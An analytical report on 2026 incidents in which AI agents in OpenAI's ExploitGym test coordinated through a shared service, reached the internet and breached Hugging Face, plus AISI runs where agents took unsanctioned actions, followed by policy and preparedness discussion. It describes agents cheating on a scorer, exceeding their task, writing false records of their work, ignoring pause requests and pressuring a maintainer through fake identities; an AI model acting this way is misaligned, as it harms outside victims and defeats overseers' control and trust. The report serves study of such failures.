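The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran it in isolated environments that should have had no open internet access, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, also took part.

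According to OpenAI, the trouble began two months earlier, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note on a shared software service asking other agents for the file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the service as a message board. They also found that they could reach the internet through the service.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
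| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note. |
| Late May | Agents use the service to reach the internet. An internal team sees some of this activity. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the test and the message board. They let the test continue. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service. OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of it, makes repairs and resumes testing. |
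| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back online. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security breach. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its agents. It starts shutting down the tests and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |

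OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms, but the information didn't reach the right people. On 27 June the responders knew that agents were using a message board. Eight days later, the leaders handling the next incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. On 17 July OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

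The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They went from their first foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also used other companies' services to store files and launch attacks, and by 19 July they had gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products. The known damage is far below $1.4 billion, the threshold for a bounded loss of control in Apollo Research's grades.

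### What the agents were after

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the board.

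Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the flaws, but they had read the published paper on the test and concluded that the scorer would also check their method. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the method, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

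OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. The document also reports that the hardest tasks, the 198 of 898 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents cooperated well enough to do things that METR doubts a single agent of similar ability could have done. One coordinator handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. The agents also got in each other's way and sometimes ignored requests to pause. Agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in.

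About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained false records of what an agent had done. These were small tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. But a human investigator who trusted the records would also have been misled, and METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more sophisticated cases.

METR's findings have other limits. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to analyse it. They couldn't question the research model. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, though METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR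 wants independent researchers to examine both questions after incidents like this, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Ten runs out of 122

Less than two weeks after the break-in, AI agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also exceeded their authority. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, two from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

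| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to approve the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. They found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

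The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agents didn't have to escape from anything. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

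One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the 10 runs are not 10 independent pieces of evidence. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. A planner therefore shouldn't read 10 in 122 as an 8% chance that an agent in ordinary use will attack someone.

### How strong the evidence is

These incidents are strong evidence that AI agents can work together outside their authority. They also show that a company can be late to detect this, even when it expects its models to be good at hacking. Before July, a sceptic could have called both claims speculative.

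The evidence for a lasting bid for power is much weaker. The July agents were trying to pass a test and ran on OpenAI's computers. Their activity fell sharply when many of their runs ended on 12 July. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. For comparison, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

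OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This detail does resemble the early stages of a takeover story. People who worry about takeover have long argued that a system with almost any goal would find such things useful, and the agents in July collected them even though their goal was trivial.

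How much the breach should change a planner's estimate of takeover depends on how likely such a breach would be in a world where people stay in control. Suppose a planner starts at 5% and thinks a breach like this is 80% likely in worlds heading for takeover but only 40% likely in others. The breach then doubles the odds of takeover, which raises the estimate to about 9.5%. But removing safeguards and setting impossible tasks would make a breach fairly likely in any world. If the planner uses 60% instead of 40%, the estimate rises only to about 6.6%.

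Faulty test environments also contributed to other incidents. Anthropic found three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and Meta reported possible rogue behaviour. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all worked with the same Israeli startup, which may have accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet. That would explain how agents got online, but not why they kept going after noticing that they were exceeding their task.

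Later disclosures suggested that AI systems also take unintended actions outside tests. On 9 October Anthropic described more unintended actions by Claude, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, Anthropic said that several of the cases occurred during regular use and all had minimal real-world effects.

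OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed and added that it "might be the last one we get". Anthropic's October disclosure was at least one more warning, though a much milder one.

### A rehearsal for the day after

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on the day of Anthropic's disclosure that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe. They thought the catastrophe would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet access, or even power and water. It might start with a swarm of agents escaping from a company's internal tests, as in July, or with a criminal using a model that anyone can get.

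The planners expected the public to turn against AI, its best-known executives and President Trump, who has been reluctant to regulate it. They also assumed that Democrats would gain strength in November's midterm elections and try to shut AI down quickly. Congress would then face two obstacles. People could keep using models they had already downloaded, and suddenly halting data-centre construction could badly damage a fragile economy.

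This exercise joins all three families of scenario in one sequence, although a government would normally give each stage to different officials.

| Stage | Family | What someone would need to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Agents or criminals cut off essential services | Loss of control, or misuse | A way to stop the attack and restore services |
| People turn against AI | Trust | Credible information about what failed and which systems are safe |
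| Congress restricts AI and investment falls | Economic | Support for workers, lenders and regions that depend on the boom |

The last stage can also make the first one worse by raising the cost of an emergency shutdown. In the earlier example, a $50 billion shutdown that would prevent $500 billion of damage was worth ordering if the chance that the alarm was genuine exceeded 10%. If the shutdown also caused a $150 billion slump in AI investment, the threshold would rise to 40%. Leaders might then leave a dangerous system running because so much of the economy depended on the companies that built it.

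The account rests largely on unnamed insiders. OpenAI confirmed that it runs "preparedness exercises" covering a range of scenarios, but said it doesn't treat them as inevitable. The details about a revolt and the Democrats remain unconfirmed. Anthropic declined to comment. Many insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, or between April and October 2027. Readers can check this forecast, although nobody has said how serious an event would have to be to count.

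The story also changed as other outlets repeated it. In the original account, the companies were planning for a disaster that people survive, followed by an argument over who was to blame. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* describes the exercises as about a rogue AI that wreaks havoc and omits the possibility of a human attacker, so a reader could easily conclude that the companies were planning for a takeover.

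The companies' preparations also serve their own interests. Curi reports that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because executives want to influence the laws that politicians would pass after a disaster. This might lead to better laws, but it wouldn't repair damage such as the loss of a town's water supply. The companies seem to put more effort into managing the backlash than into limiting the damage.

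Policy researchers outside the industry have prepared for a crisis too. *After the AI Crash* (March 2026) starts from a collapse in AI investment that could resemble the 2008 financial crisis. It predicts that Congress would rush to find a reform agenda and drop any proposal that took time to draft. If so, anyone with a bill ready would have a great deal of influence, whether the crisis was technical or financial.

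### Four scenarios for chief executives

Shortly after OpenAI released its Astra model in September, Axios' *The 4 ways that AI could play out* gave chief executives four scenarios to consider:

- **The optimists are right.** AI keeps improving quickly and begins to reason and act better than people, so companies have to reorganise. The writer treats this as his main assumption.
- **A catastrophe hits.** A widespread cyberattack or an engineered virus causes a severe backlash. He assumes that something like this will happen within 18 months.
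- **Politicians try to shut AI down.** An accident, job losses or unpopular data centres could be enough to turn Democrats against it.
- **The messy middle continues.** AI keeps advancing, but companies take longer than expected to connect it to their data and systems.

The first of these scenarios could lead to the second, and the second to the third, all within two years, so they aren't alternatives like the four boxes of a grid. A chief executive who planned only for the most likely one would miss the sequence that the AI companies were rehearsing.

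In the catastrophe scenario, "a bad actor" releases the virus or launches the attack. The article's introduction mentions OpenAI's rogue agents, but they have no role in this scenario. None of the four scenarios includes an AI takeover.

Most of a company's preparations for a disaster would help regardless of who or what caused it, but the cause affects what the company should do with its own AI. After an attack by a criminal, a supermarket could reasonably keep using an AI system to order stock. If the same kind of system had escaped its developer's control, the supermarket might have to switch its own off for weeks, so it would need staff who could order stock by hand.

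The article's advice is mostly about communication, such as explaining to employees, before anything goes wrong, how the company uses AI. That may reduce the backlash inside one firm, but only a practical test would show whether the firm could operate without AI.

### Rules that might have helped in July

American planning after the breach still relied heavily on voluntary measures. According to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), the White House had set up a voluntary framework that could give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models, but AI companies faced no mandatory national one. Officials could, however, act against particular products, as the Commerce Department did in June when it forced Anthropic to take two models offline.

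Reviewing models before release would probably have missed the research model behind most of the July break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

*AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes two bills that would go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of frontier models to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those models. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious incidents.

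A kill switch would have made little difference in July, since OpenAI was able to stop the tests once it understood what was happening. But it took until 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the break-in, to find and shut down one more version from the same model family.

The value of the reporting bill would depend on when its seven-day reporting period began. Counting from the alert of 27 June, OpenAI would have had to report by 4 July, a week before the attack on Hugging Face. Had the period begun when OpenAI discovered the administrator-level compromise on 5 July, the deadline would have been 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. A period starting on 20 July would have made the report too late to prevent anything. A law that clearly covers break-ins to a developer's own systems would therefore be much more useful than one that applies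 only once there is an outside victim.

### Government exercises up to December

Governments and military alliances also held or planned several exercises in the second half of 2026.

| Exercise | Participants | Threat or task |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise in Washington, July | Members of Congress | AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan |
| Crossed Swords, November | NATO and partner countries | Training in offensive cyber operations, with AI agents |
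| Cyber Coalition, December | 29 NATO members and five partners | Attacks on national infrastructure by an unnamed enemy |
| Joint G7 exercises, planned | Finance authorities, possibly with banks | AI-enabled cyberattacks on the financial sector |

The day after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the July exercise, which treated AI as a weapon in the hands of a rival state. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that participants in Crossed Swords used AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak programme in November. The training gives soldiers experience of what agents can do, but it also means armed forces are learning to depend on them.

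The evidence for the G7 plan is second-hand. In *NATO Conducted A Cyberattack Exercise Called “Crossed Swords”*, Snyder quotes a report that finance ministers and central bankers agreed to the exercises in Bangkok on 15 October. His own hints of a link between military exercises and later outages deserve no weight.

Cyber Coalition was closest to the disaster that the AI companies expect. About 1,800 people spent seven days defending virtual versions of their own countries, according to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026). Attackers tried to cripple Ireland's electricity grid and interfere with its satellite communications while participants watched alarming headlines and misinformation. One of the two Irish teams lost control for 10 or 15 minutes before recovering. The exercise therefore tested infrastructure and trust together. However, human hackers played the enemy, and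 the newspaper found AI "oddly peripheral" to the action.

Much of this practice would still help against a rogue system. Engineers restart a power grid in much the same way whoever attacked it. But when the attacker is an agent that has escaped from a developer, rather than another state, there is a company that may be able to stop it within minutes, provided somebody works out which one to call. Hugging Face and OpenAI made the connection only after comparing notes on 20 July. The RAND exercise in which rogue agents attacked the world's computers comes closer to this problem, and planners could make the attacker in Cyber Coalition a rogue agent without changing the damage to the grid.

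National risk registers, which set out the emergencies a country should prepare for, could draw the same distinction. A hospital already knows from an entry for cyberattacks to expect a loss of power or data. The entry could also list who has the authority and technical means to stop an AI system, and how quickly they could act. Eurasia Review proposes a similar test for military systems, in which accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorised actions within the time the mission allows.

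The op-ed illustrates the test with an operator who suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a second agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service. The organisers would need to check where the shipments actually went, because they would count this as a success if they ended the exercise when the confirmation appeared.
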